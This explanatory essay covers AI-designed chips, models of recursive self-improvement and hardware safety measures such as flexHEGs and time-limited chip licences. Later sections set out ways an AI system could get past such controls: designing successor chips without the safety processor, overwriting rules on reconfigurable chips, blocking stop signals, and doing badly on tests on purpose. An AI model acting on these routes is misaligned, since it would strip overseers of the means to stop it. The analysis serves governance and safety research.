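The startup Verkor attempted far more of the process with Design Conductor, a program that directs several sessions of existing language models. Krishna and colleagues, who built it, gave it a 219-word specification for a small processor based on RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions. The specification included a target clock speed of 1.6 gigahertz and a simple five-stage pipeline, which works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. Design Conductor also had Spike, a program that simulates how a correct RISC-V processor behaves.

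Design Conductor wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the logic and tested each part. It then ran test programs on the simulated processor and compared every result with Spike's. In one test, a register (a small storage slot in the processor) received the wrong value. Design Conductor wrote a script to search the records and found that, after a jump to another part of the program, the processor was still executing instructions it should have thrown away. Once the tests passed, Design Conductor used reports from the layout tools to make the circuit faster and took several variants to a finished layout file.

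An AI agent took 12 hours to design a complete RISC-V CPU. The best variant reached 1.48 gigahertz, short of the target, and performed roughly as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody has manufactured it. The layout used an academic kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, so the clock speed is an estimate for a process that no factory runs.

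Krishna and colleagues say that no person intervened, but they acknowledge that much depended on the 219 words. When they left out a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a much slower processor. It also reasoned about circuits as if they were software, and once concluded that fewer lines of code would mean a shorter delay in the chip. It corrected this mistake using the timing reports. Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will remain critical for guiding such systems.

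Some people in the industry objected that the language models had probably seen open RISC-V designs in training. Verkor's follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), reports that the system took about 80 hours to build an accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations, for a method of compressing a language model's working memory. Copying is less likely in this case, since public designs for such a chip are presumably much rarer, but this account also comes from the company itself.

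Verkor believes its processor is the first that an autonomous agent has taken from specification to layout file, but AI had designed a processor before. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes one whose logic an AI method generated in under five hours from examples of inputs and outputs. It ran Linux and was about as fast as an Intel 486SX, a chip from the early 1990s. The researchers also had it manufactured and tested it on a working board, according to *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design*.

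AI agents also reduce the number of people a project needs. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person working evenings and weekends directed a group of agents and went from scratch to tape-out in five weeks. The chip was a small one on a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many designers share.

### Choosing the architecture

In August 2026, the startup Architect Labs claimed AI had designed almost all of Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models in devices such as robots and drones. Two human architects drafted the architectural specification, according to R&D World. The company says its AI system then produced the logic, the tests and the basic software in under two weeks. When the architects changed the specification, a new version was running within 48 hours.

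Redwood runs only on a reconfigurable chip, a field-programmable gate array. The trade report *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) separates what the company measured from what it projected:

| Hardware running the small language model Qwen3 0.6B | Tokens (word fragments) per second | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood on a reconfigurable chip, 250 MHz | 12.1 | Measured |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, 1,020 MHz | 28 | Measured |
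| Redwood as a dedicated 8-nanometre chip | 49 | Projected |

The analyst Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The company's main claim, that Redwood does 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's module, relies on the projection. The measured result does not refute the claim, because reconfigurable chips are usually slower than dedicated ones. But for the claim to hold, the dedicated chip would have to run the model four times as fast as the existing version.

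Architect Labs gave its AI agents more freedom in designing Frostbite, a general-purpose processor. According to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*, the team chose the programs the processor had to run well and the criteria for judging it. The agents read research papers, compared architectures and settled on an unusual one that represents a program as a graph and computes by rewriting pairs of connected nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the processor can rewrite many of them at once.

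In simulation, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core across 25 programs. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* gives a more useful figure of 3.83 times for the 15 programs that the agents had not used to tune the design. Results on those 15 ranged from 1.15 to 23.12 times. The conventional core was fairly simple, and Architect Labs will not name it, citing legal reasons. Comparisons with stronger processors are still to come.

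Figures for any chip that nobody has made may be unreliable. Many numbers in the agents' first 141-page plan for Frostbite turned out to be physically impossible. The estimated clock speed fell from 800 megahertz early on to 500 in the final layout, and it may fall again when the chip is manufactured. Even so, Frostbite weakens the claim that AI only implements architectures that people have chosen, because the agents chose this one themselves, using criteria that people set.

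### A chip that exists

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the strongest example of a manufactured chip that AI helped design. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom for inference (running trained models). In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI says that AI helped its engineers explore designs, shorten the cycle of testing and revision, and improve the arithmetic circuits. It has not claimed that AI invented the architecture. At the Hot Chips conference, it said AI had improved one type of multiplier by 56 per cent over a human baseline and had shrunk the chip's matrix units by 10 per cent.

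Nobody outside OpenAI has checked these gains. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, note that the company did not state the exact conditions behind its chip-area figures. They watched the chip run language models in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the performance numbers. Their visit is good evidence that the chip works, but it can't show how much AI contributed to the chip.

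OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members, which they still consider extremely fast. They see the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but also credit a skilled team, heavy spending and pragmatic decisions. Broadcom, which handled the silicon implementation, also contributed its experience, according to Avcıoğlu (2026) in *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom*. We cannot tell how many months AI saved without a similar project that did not use AI for comparison.

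The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chip, and Celestica helped with the boards and racks. OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production in August 2026 and planned to begin using it by the end of the year. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Jalapeño is not designed for training new models. OpenAI's models have therefore not yet helped to design the hardware that will train their successors.

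### From designing a chip to moving onto it

Ricursive Intelligence wants to complete that loop, with AI models designing chips that train and run better models. When it raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion in January 2026, Goldie said the company ultimately aimed "to use AI to design its own silicon substrate". At the time, it had no commercial chip and no public benchmark results, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. Its first target is narrower than that goal. Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* describes a platform that handles physical layout and final checks after the specification, architecture and logic are complete.

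Ricursive has since trained its own language model for the platform and released a general-purpose version. In *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, the company says it built the model to "begin closing the loop" between models and hardware. But it designed the model to train and run efficiently on Nvidia's chips, so the hardware in that loop still comes from another company.

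Architect Labs has tried a small version of the loop with Redwood. Its researchers ran the language model Qwen3 on the reconfigurable chip, which can be changed without going back to a factory. They connected the model to their AI design system and used it to look for ways to improve its own operation. The system found several improvements, in the circuit's timing and in the low-level programs that run on it. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement. Of these cases, it comes closest to a system redesigning its own hardware, but Qwen3 was one component of a larger system, and the researchers had installed it and set its task.

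AI also helps with the software needed to move a model onto a new chip. Within two months, OpenAI's engineers used the company's coding system to get three models running well on Jalapeño, though they had not originally planned for those models. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as programs written by human experts. The engineers picked the models and already had the chips in their laboratory.

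No model in these cases ordered a chip, made it, installed it or moved itself onto it. Some of these steps depend more on permission than on ability. An agent that can run design tools for 80 hours could presumably also order a chip from a factory if someone gave it an account and a budget, though people would still have to make the chip and install it.

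## How fast could AI and its hardware improve each other?

People can correct a machine's successor only if they have time to examine it before the next one arrives. With two years between generations, engineers could test a new system, find its faults and change the plans for the next one, but if a new generation arrived every week, several later systems would already be at work before they finished testing the first. The argument's fourth premise, that people cannot check the redesigns, therefore depends partly on how quickly new generations arrive.

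In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives other reasons to care about speed. Faster AI research would probably improve the abilities of AI systems more than it helped safety research or a company's deliberation. Bigger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. Ord adds that progress can be dangerous without accelerating forever, because a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year.

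### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could help produce better AI. In the software loop, AI improves the training methods, the data and the programs around a model, while the chips stay the same. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (lithography machines), so the same number of factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and mine the raw materials.

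Each feedback loop has a delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, though improvements made after training can take much less. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but they would need about 12 months to print as many chips as already exist. Davidson and colleagues infer the 12-month figure from how quickly Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled, so it is a rough estimate. Building a new factory takes years.

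They expect AI to automate the software loop first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip research relies on specialised knowledge that experts, mostly outside the AI companies, pass on to apprentices, and its experiments need real materials. Chip production also needs advanced robots. The table gives their estimates for each loop on its own, once AI does all the work. Effective compute means computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

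| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Software research may not scale this way, since doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of good ideas. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough and leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

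Some hardware redesigns in the chip technology loop take much longer than others. Designing a new chip layout for an existing production line is fairly quick. A new lithography machine has to be invented, built and installed before it can print anything, and Ord cites designing a successor to today's most advanced lithography as an example of a loop that takes decades.

### How quickly the doublings could come

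Better AI does more research, but the remaining improvements are usually harder to find. A simple model represents this balance with one number, *r* (unrelated to the *r* in Conitzer's game). Each time total research effort doubles, capability doubles *r* times. If *r* = 2, doubling the total effort quadruples capability.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that its monthly effort grows in proportion to its capability. Doubling capability requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before. But the AI is also twice as productive after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. With *r* = 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, which AI does at twice the speed, so it takes 0.71 times as long.

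The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| *r* | First three doublings, in months | Limit on the total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96 | None |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | None |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | None |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | About 110 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | About 41 months |
| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4 | About 30 months |

At *r* = 1 the process runs at a constant pace. Below 1 it keeps slowing down, and above 1 it keeps speeding up. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for software research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes a process in which the third doubling takes eight years and one in which every possible doubling happens within three years, so the estimate does very little to narrow down how fast progress would be.

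The model also makes strong assumptions. It treats capability as a single number and keeps *r* constant, although *r* should fall as a technology approaches its physical limits. It assumes that a system with twice the capability does twice the research. It ignores any delay between having an idea and using it, and it assumes that research never runs short of chips or data.

In the last three rows, the model produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time. Nobody expects this to happen, and Ord proves a condition that shows why it would be so difficult. If a loop proceeds in separate steps, capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the steps shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. If there is a shortest possible step, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much it improves with each step.

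Ord illustrates the condition with a 1985 calculation by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Each doubling needs the same amount of work, which is even more favourable than *r* = 3.6. But factories would also have to deliver new generations of chips within days, then minutes, then seconds.

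### What a slow step does to the whole cycle

Suppose, again for illustration, that a new chip takes 12 months to design and 6 months to manufacture. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the cycle would fall from 18 months to 7.2, which is 2.5 times faster. If AI made the design work instant, the cycle would still take 6 months, which is only three times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole.

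Manufacturing a chip can already take longer than designing it. OpenAI says the design of its Jalapeño chip took nine months, but most of the chips will probably not arrive until the end of 2027. Part of that wait is the time needed to reach large production volumes, which an AI would also need because it could not train a successor on one working sample.

A slow factory gives people regular opportunities to intervene, but it does not limit how much changes between them. Ord points out that a loop of fixed length can still produce faster-than-exponential growth if each step brings a larger proportional gain than the last. For example, a new chip might arrive every six months and allow a system twice as capable the first time, four times as capable the next and sixteen times as capable after that. Inspectors would have the same six months each time to understand a larger jump in capability.

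The delays may also shrink. Ord expects AI to shorten each loop until it reaches a minimum time, after which progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate and eventually level off. Davidson and colleagues consider a gradual case fairly plausible, in which software and chip research are too weak to accelerate on their own and progress speeds up only as industry expands. They also take seriously a rapid case, in which software improves at least a millionfold within months and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster. People would have years to respond in the gradual case, but in the rapid case they might lose most of that time before the first new factory opened.

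### Can a system improve itself without hardware and data?

Software gains come first in the rapid case, so much depends on how far a system can improve itself on its existing chips. Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that it cannot improve very far. He starts from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement).

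If a system devotes part of its intelligence to improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall notes that Bostrom does not consider recalcitrance that rises as the system becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects eventually cancel, and intelligence grows linearly. In the model above, Bostrom's case corresponds to *r* = 1 and Benthall's alternative to *r* = 0.5, so they disagree about how quickly easy improvements run out.

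To find out which is more realistic, Benthall examines prediction, a skill that helps with almost any goal. He imagines a system that starts with some beliefs about how likely each hypothesis is and updates them by the rules of probability when it receives data. It has four ways to predict better:

- It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, up to the maximum speed of its hardware.
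- It could start from better beliefs, but without new data it has no way of knowing which beliefs are better.
- It can get better data, which means interacting with the outside world.

A system can therefore make only limited gains by rewriting its own program, and after that it needs faster hardware and more informative data. Both depend on its surroundings and may become harder to obtain as it improves. Benthall acknowledges that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

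The weakness in Benthall's argument is that real limits can still be very far away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The fact that hardware has a maximum speed did not rule out those gains. If Davidson and colleagues are even roughly right that software could become a trillion times more efficient, a system could far surpass people before it reached Benthall's limits.

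Benthall's argument about the outside world is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly when developers also use more computing power for training. If this limit is inherent to algorithms, a system confined to its present chips would soon stop gaining from better software. But the pattern may instead have arisen because researchers expected to have larger computers every year and looked for methods that suit them. The evidence does not yet show which explanation is correct.

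Research also uses computing power for experiments, and a million AI researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra researchers can replace extra computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and other colleagues, describe the findings as inconclusive.

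Robot-run factories would be a different answer to Benthall. They would make the supply of hardware part of the self-improvement loop, so it would no longer depend on outside cooperation. Mines, power and raw materials would still limit this machine-run industry. No such industry exists, so this answer is conjecture for now, whereas the software gains are documented.

### What companies measured in 2026

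Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed account of how AI affects research inside an AI company. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

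Claude made the most striking progress on tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is, so the latest result does not mean that real training became 52 times faster. But the results do show that Claude overtook people at this kind of work in under a year.

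Anthropic's models can catch some of the mistakes researchers make in choosing what to work on, but they do not yet have better judgement than a researcher who is doing well. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the suggestion from one of the models, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

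Amdahl's law already applies to Anthropic, which found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude could write so much of the code. This is worrying for human control because the slow step is the one where people check the work. A company that wants to move faster has a strong reason to hand that step to AI too, and Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they are merged.

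Anthropic describes three possible futures. The trend could stall, perhaps because chip factories or power grids cannot keep up. AI could do most of the work while people still choose the direction, which the company thinks is where things are heading. Or AI systems could build their own successors as fast as the available computing power allows. Anthropic, which sells the technology, considers a stall unlikely because none of the trends it measures has slowed yet.

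Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which corresponds to *r* = 1. At that value, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last unless research effort also doubles. With a fixed number of researchers and chips, each of the 4.5 points must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent to keep progress from slowing.

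They estimate that each point has recently raised it by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. Sixteen gains of 9 per cent compound to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms increases research effort by only about half. In the simple model, each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing.

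This is the best available evidence that AI is not yet speeding up its own research enough to cause runaway improvement, but it is fragile. The fourfold gain is staff opinion from a poll about Mythos Preview, whereas the index score is for Opus 4.8. If staff overestimated the gain, the true figure is even further below 15 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

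Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In a METR note (2026), they call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The pace of progress alone would not show whether improvements are amplifying one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that progress can be rapid without this amplification, and that amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Ord wants AI companies to report how long each loop takes them, which outsiders could at least track.

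AI might also accelerate only in some skills. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to improve fastest at work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. A system could become excellent at making algorithms more efficient but remain mediocre at fixing a production line. That would put the software loop further ahead of the two hardware loops.

### The physical steps that people still hold

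The 15 per cent threshold leaves out growth in chips, which would make acceleration easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI speeding up several fields of research at once, with the resulting wealth paying for more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other fields. Real growth would hit some limit first, but the simulation suggests that even a small contribution to hardware could matter a great deal.

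People currently have a say in every part of that contribution. They grant permission for data centres and connect them to the grid, pay for tape-out, run the chip factories, build the lithography machines and install the finished processors. Some already refuse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. The residents slowed the growth of the hardware that AI research uses, although they were not trying to control a superintelligence.

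The chip technology loop would also depend on several countries. Davidson and colleagues name Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands alongside the United States. A government that controlled a supplier nobody could quickly replace could hold up the whole chain. The chip production loop would spread power even more widely, across mining, construction and energy.

The software loop gives these people much less power. It would run on existing chips, so refusing to manufacture new ones would not interrupt it. Davidson and colleagues expect the owners of the largest stock of chips and the best algorithms to control this loop, possibly within a single company. The owners could still cut the power to their data centres, but they would have only weeks or months to decide, and they would have the most to gain from continuing. Factories therefore give people the most leverage over the slower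 loops, where they also have the most time to act.

Factory robots alone would not end that leverage, because an owner can switch off a robot-run factory as easily as a staffed one. The leverage would end if AI systems also ran the power supply, repairs and security, so that they no longer depended on anyone who could refuse to help. It could also end much earlier, without any robots, if companies and governments came to depend so heavily on the next generation of chips that none of them was willing to stop production.

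## Can safety rules be built into hardware so that they stay there?

Some engineers would build safety rules into a system's hardware, because a system that can edit its own software could delete any rule stored there. The idea began in science fiction. In 1942 the writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws, which *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (Singer, 2009) describes and criticises. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey people, unless an order conflicts with the first law. It must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

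In Asimov's stories, the laws are built so deeply into a robot's brain that breaking one would wreck its circuits, as the university course page *The Importance of Issac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* explains. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* mentions a 1947 story in which some robots lack the clause against letting humans come to harm through inaction, and by 1985 Asimov had added a law about the good of humanity as a whole. Even in fiction, the laws needed revision, and the robots' makers could leave part of them out.

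A safety rule built into hardware could fail in four ways. People may not be able to state the rule precisely enough for a circuit to apply it. The circuit may not detect what matters, such as the distant effects of an action. The machine's successor may lack the circuit. Finally, someone who wants a machine without the rule may hold the keys to the hardware or own the factory that makes it.

### Rules that a circuit can apply

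Louis Del Monte, a physicist who had led microelectronics work at IBM and Honeywell, wanted to build Asimov's laws into hardware. *Hard-Wired AI* (Faggella, 2015) reports that he wanted solid-state circuits to filter a machine's actions and block any that would hurt people. A podcast summary from Emerj adds that he called these circuits Asimov chips. Each would use a fixed decision tree to determine whether an action would harm a person. Del Monte accepted some chance of error, but he thought a machine with such a chip would never crush someone's hand while trying to shake it.

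Del Monte was reacting to a Swiss experiment with robots that searched for food and could turn on a light when they found it, so that others could join them. Researchers copied the programs of the most successful robots into the next generation. After about 50 generations some robots had stopped cooperating, and by the 200th none of them turned on its light, because robots that signaled tended to get pushed away from the food. Del Monte concluded that software could not be trusted. But the lights were hardware, and the robots still had them, so making a part permanent does not determine how the machine will use it.

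A filter is harder to ignore than a light, since every command to the motors has to pass through it. The handshake is also a favorable example for Del Monte, because a sensor can measure the pressure in a robot's hand and a circuit can cut the power above a set limit. But no sensor measures harm, which depends on more than physical force. Surgeons, for example, cut people open to help them. A rule against letting people come to harm through inaction would also cover smoking, mountaineering and wars the machine had no part in, so a machine that applied it strictly would stop people from doing many ordinary things, such as leaving the house.

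Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, proposes both kinds of rules. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he would fix the architecture of AI systems so that they could act only to achieve objectives set by people, an approach he calls objective-driven AI. Guardrails would limit how a system pursues those objectives. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists several, including submission to humans, empathy, not running people over, and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers could define the rule about the arm almost as exactly as a pressure limit, but nobody knows how to define empathy that way.

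Rules about computing are easier to state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, which so far exists only as a design. It would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This second processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could stop the chip from working.

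One possible rule is a limit on the computation used to train a model. The limit is a number, so a circuit can apply it without interpretation. When several chips contribute operations to a result, their guarantee processors attach signed receipts, add up the operations, and block any further step that would take the total over the limit.

The same devices could refuse to continue training a model that failed a safety test, but this rule would be much less exact. Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to test a model's capabilities reliably when its developer may have trained it to do badly on the tests. Verifying which goals a model was trained to follow is also hard, because models may not have precisely defined goals. Hardware can exactly apply only rules about quantities, places and dates, and none of these rules forbids harm. A limit on training could stop people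 from building a superintelligence, but it would not determine how a finished one behaves.

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, proposed a more general safeguard, hardware that would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it met a written specification. An AI system could do the harder job of finding the proof, and the chip would only have to check it. A small, simple checker could therefore vet a program that no person could understand.

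Somebody would still have to write the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the flexHEG designer David Dalrymple, divides the task into a specification of what counts as safe, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. If the specification mentions harm, its writers face the same difficulty as Del Monte. The verifier's proof also covers only what the world model includes.

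### What the circuit can detect

*Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) describes a prototype built at Princeton that resembles Del Monte's filter. Its layout is borrowed from nuclear inspections, where the host country and the inspectors each supply part of the measuring equipment. A language model turns a user's request into commands for a robot. The commands travel over a one-way link to a separate box, which checks them before they reach the motors. The box never receives the request, so the wording of a request cannot exempt a command from the check.

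In one example, a user tells the robot to put a metal cube into a shipping container. This is harmless if the cube is aluminium and dangerous if it is uranium, but the commands to the robot's arm are the same. The box first works out which possibilities it cannot exclude at a chosen level of confidence, such as 90 per cent. If several remain, it uses stored knowledge to discard the unreasonable ones. It then estimates whether another measurement, such as having the robot weigh the cube or use a Geiger counter, might change the decision and be worth the effort. If the box finds the plan unsafe or cannot verify it, it silently drops the command.

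This improves on a filter that checks only the commands, and it works because someone can measure the cube before the robot moves it. No instrument can measure in advance what a letter, a share purchase or a new chip design will lead to, and a superintelligence might act mostly through such things and rarely move a robot arm. Glaser and colleagues designed the box to stop people from misusing robots, so its success would be little evidence that it could stop a machine that was trying to get round it. The box also relies on a lot of software, which stays in place only as long as nobody else can edit it.

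FlexHEGs would have a similar limitation. When a model searches a computer system for vulnerabilities, the computation is the same whether somebody wants to repair them or exploit them, so the guarantee processor cannot distinguish the two cases. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends partly on the hope that people will learn to describe such differences in technical terms.

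The guardrails Yann LeCun proposed for AI systems could fail even if they never changed. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions, then chooses the actions with the lowest cost. Part of the cost is fixed, and training cannot alter it. A guardrail against running people over would belong in this part, but it would rely on the learned parts of the system to determine whether a predicted scene contains a person. If further learning made those parts worse at recognising someone in a wheelchair, a car controlled by the system might not stop for that person, even though its guardrail was unchanged.

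### Rules and successors

De Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, called Asimov's idea naive. He expected artificial brains to be too complex to design directly, so they would have to be evolved. Engineers would write instructions for growing a circuit, change the instructions at random and keep the versions that performed best.

The forum post *Are you a Cosmist or a Terran?* reproduces a passage in which de Garis discusses built-in prohibitions. He argues that people might include circuitry to prevent a machine from turning against them, but random mutations in the growth instructions would then produce different circuits and make the machine behave unpredictably. He thought machines had to evolve to reach ultra-intelligence, so he saw no way to avoid this risk by freezing the design.

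An engineer could put a safety rule on a separate chip that does not evolve. The chip would stay the same, but the rest of the machine would keep evolving. If the rule limited performance, selection would favour any variant that performed well without triggering the rule.

Chip designers and their AI agents mostly change circuits deliberately, but a system that designs its successor can also deliberately leave out a built-in safety rule. If the system runs on a reconfigurable chip, it would not need a new one, because it could overwrite a rule stored in the configuration file as easily as it could overwrite software.

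Designers could try to extend the rule to successors by forbidding the system to build any machine that lacks the same rule. They would then have to decide whether "building" includes work such as the improvements that OpenAI's models made to parts of the Jalapeño chip. Including such work would stop AI from doing ordinary engineering, but exempting it would let a system contribute to its successor one component at a time.

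Some newer proposals deal better with successors that are only new software. On Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware, every rewritten version of a program would need its own proof before it could run. FlexHEGs could encrypt a model's weights so that only other approved flexHEG devices could decrypt them. If the encryption held, the model could not escape the hardware's safety rules by copying itself to ordinary chips.

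But the hardware has to let some results out, or the system would be useless. The system could output the layout of a chip with no guarantee processor, along with instructions for training a new model on it, without breaking any rule about how much it computes or where its weights go. To stop the new chip, somebody would have to recognise that the layout lacked the processor, or refuse to manufacture the chip.

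### A chip that needs a licence

An operating licence is the clearest example of a hardwired rule that would work. The chip contains the licence issuer's public key. The issuer uses the matching private key to sign a licence that names the chip and gives an expiry date. If the signature is valid, the chip works until that date, then stops unless it has received a valid new licence. To track the date, the chip needs a clock or counter that nobody but the issuer can reset.

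Petrie and colleagues consider a time-limited licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The owner of a data centre, or an AI system that controlled its network, could block a stop signal. Blocking messages would not keep a licensed chip running, because the chip stops unless its licence is renewed. The rule is also precise, and the chip can check everything needed to apply it. The chip doesn't have to detect whether the system is doing harm, because people judge that when they decide whether to renew the licence.

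Suppose that a superintelligence runs on a million such chips, with 90-day licences that expire on evenly spread dates. People become worried and stop renewing the licences. By then, one factory has begun to make 50,000 chips a month to a new design that is twice as fast and lacks the mechanism. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Days after renewals stop | Licensed chips still working | Chips without the mechanism | Total computing power, in licensed chips |
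|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 667,000 | 50,000 | 767,000 |
| 60 | 333,000 | 100,000 | 533,000 |
| 90 | 0 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

Every chip that contains the mechanism has stopped by day 90, as the licence's designers intended, and the system never breaks the cryptography. But the system still has 30 per cent of its computing power, on chips made without the mechanism, which people cannot switch off by withholding a licence. By day 300 it has as much computing power as it started with. If every factory had built the mechanism into its chips, the system would have had none left on day 90. How well the licence works therefore depends on who controls chip manufacture.

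A shorter licence would stop the chips sooner, but a brief failure at the issuer could shut down useful systems everywhere. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips fall back to a basic set of safe tasks when a licence expires. They accept that some people will always have access to chips outside the scheme, such as stockpiles or consumer graphics cards, so they expect flexHEGs to govern only the most computing-intensive AI. This is a serious limitation if software keeps improving, because a system of a given ability will need less hardware each year and unlicensed chips will be able to run increasingly capable systems.

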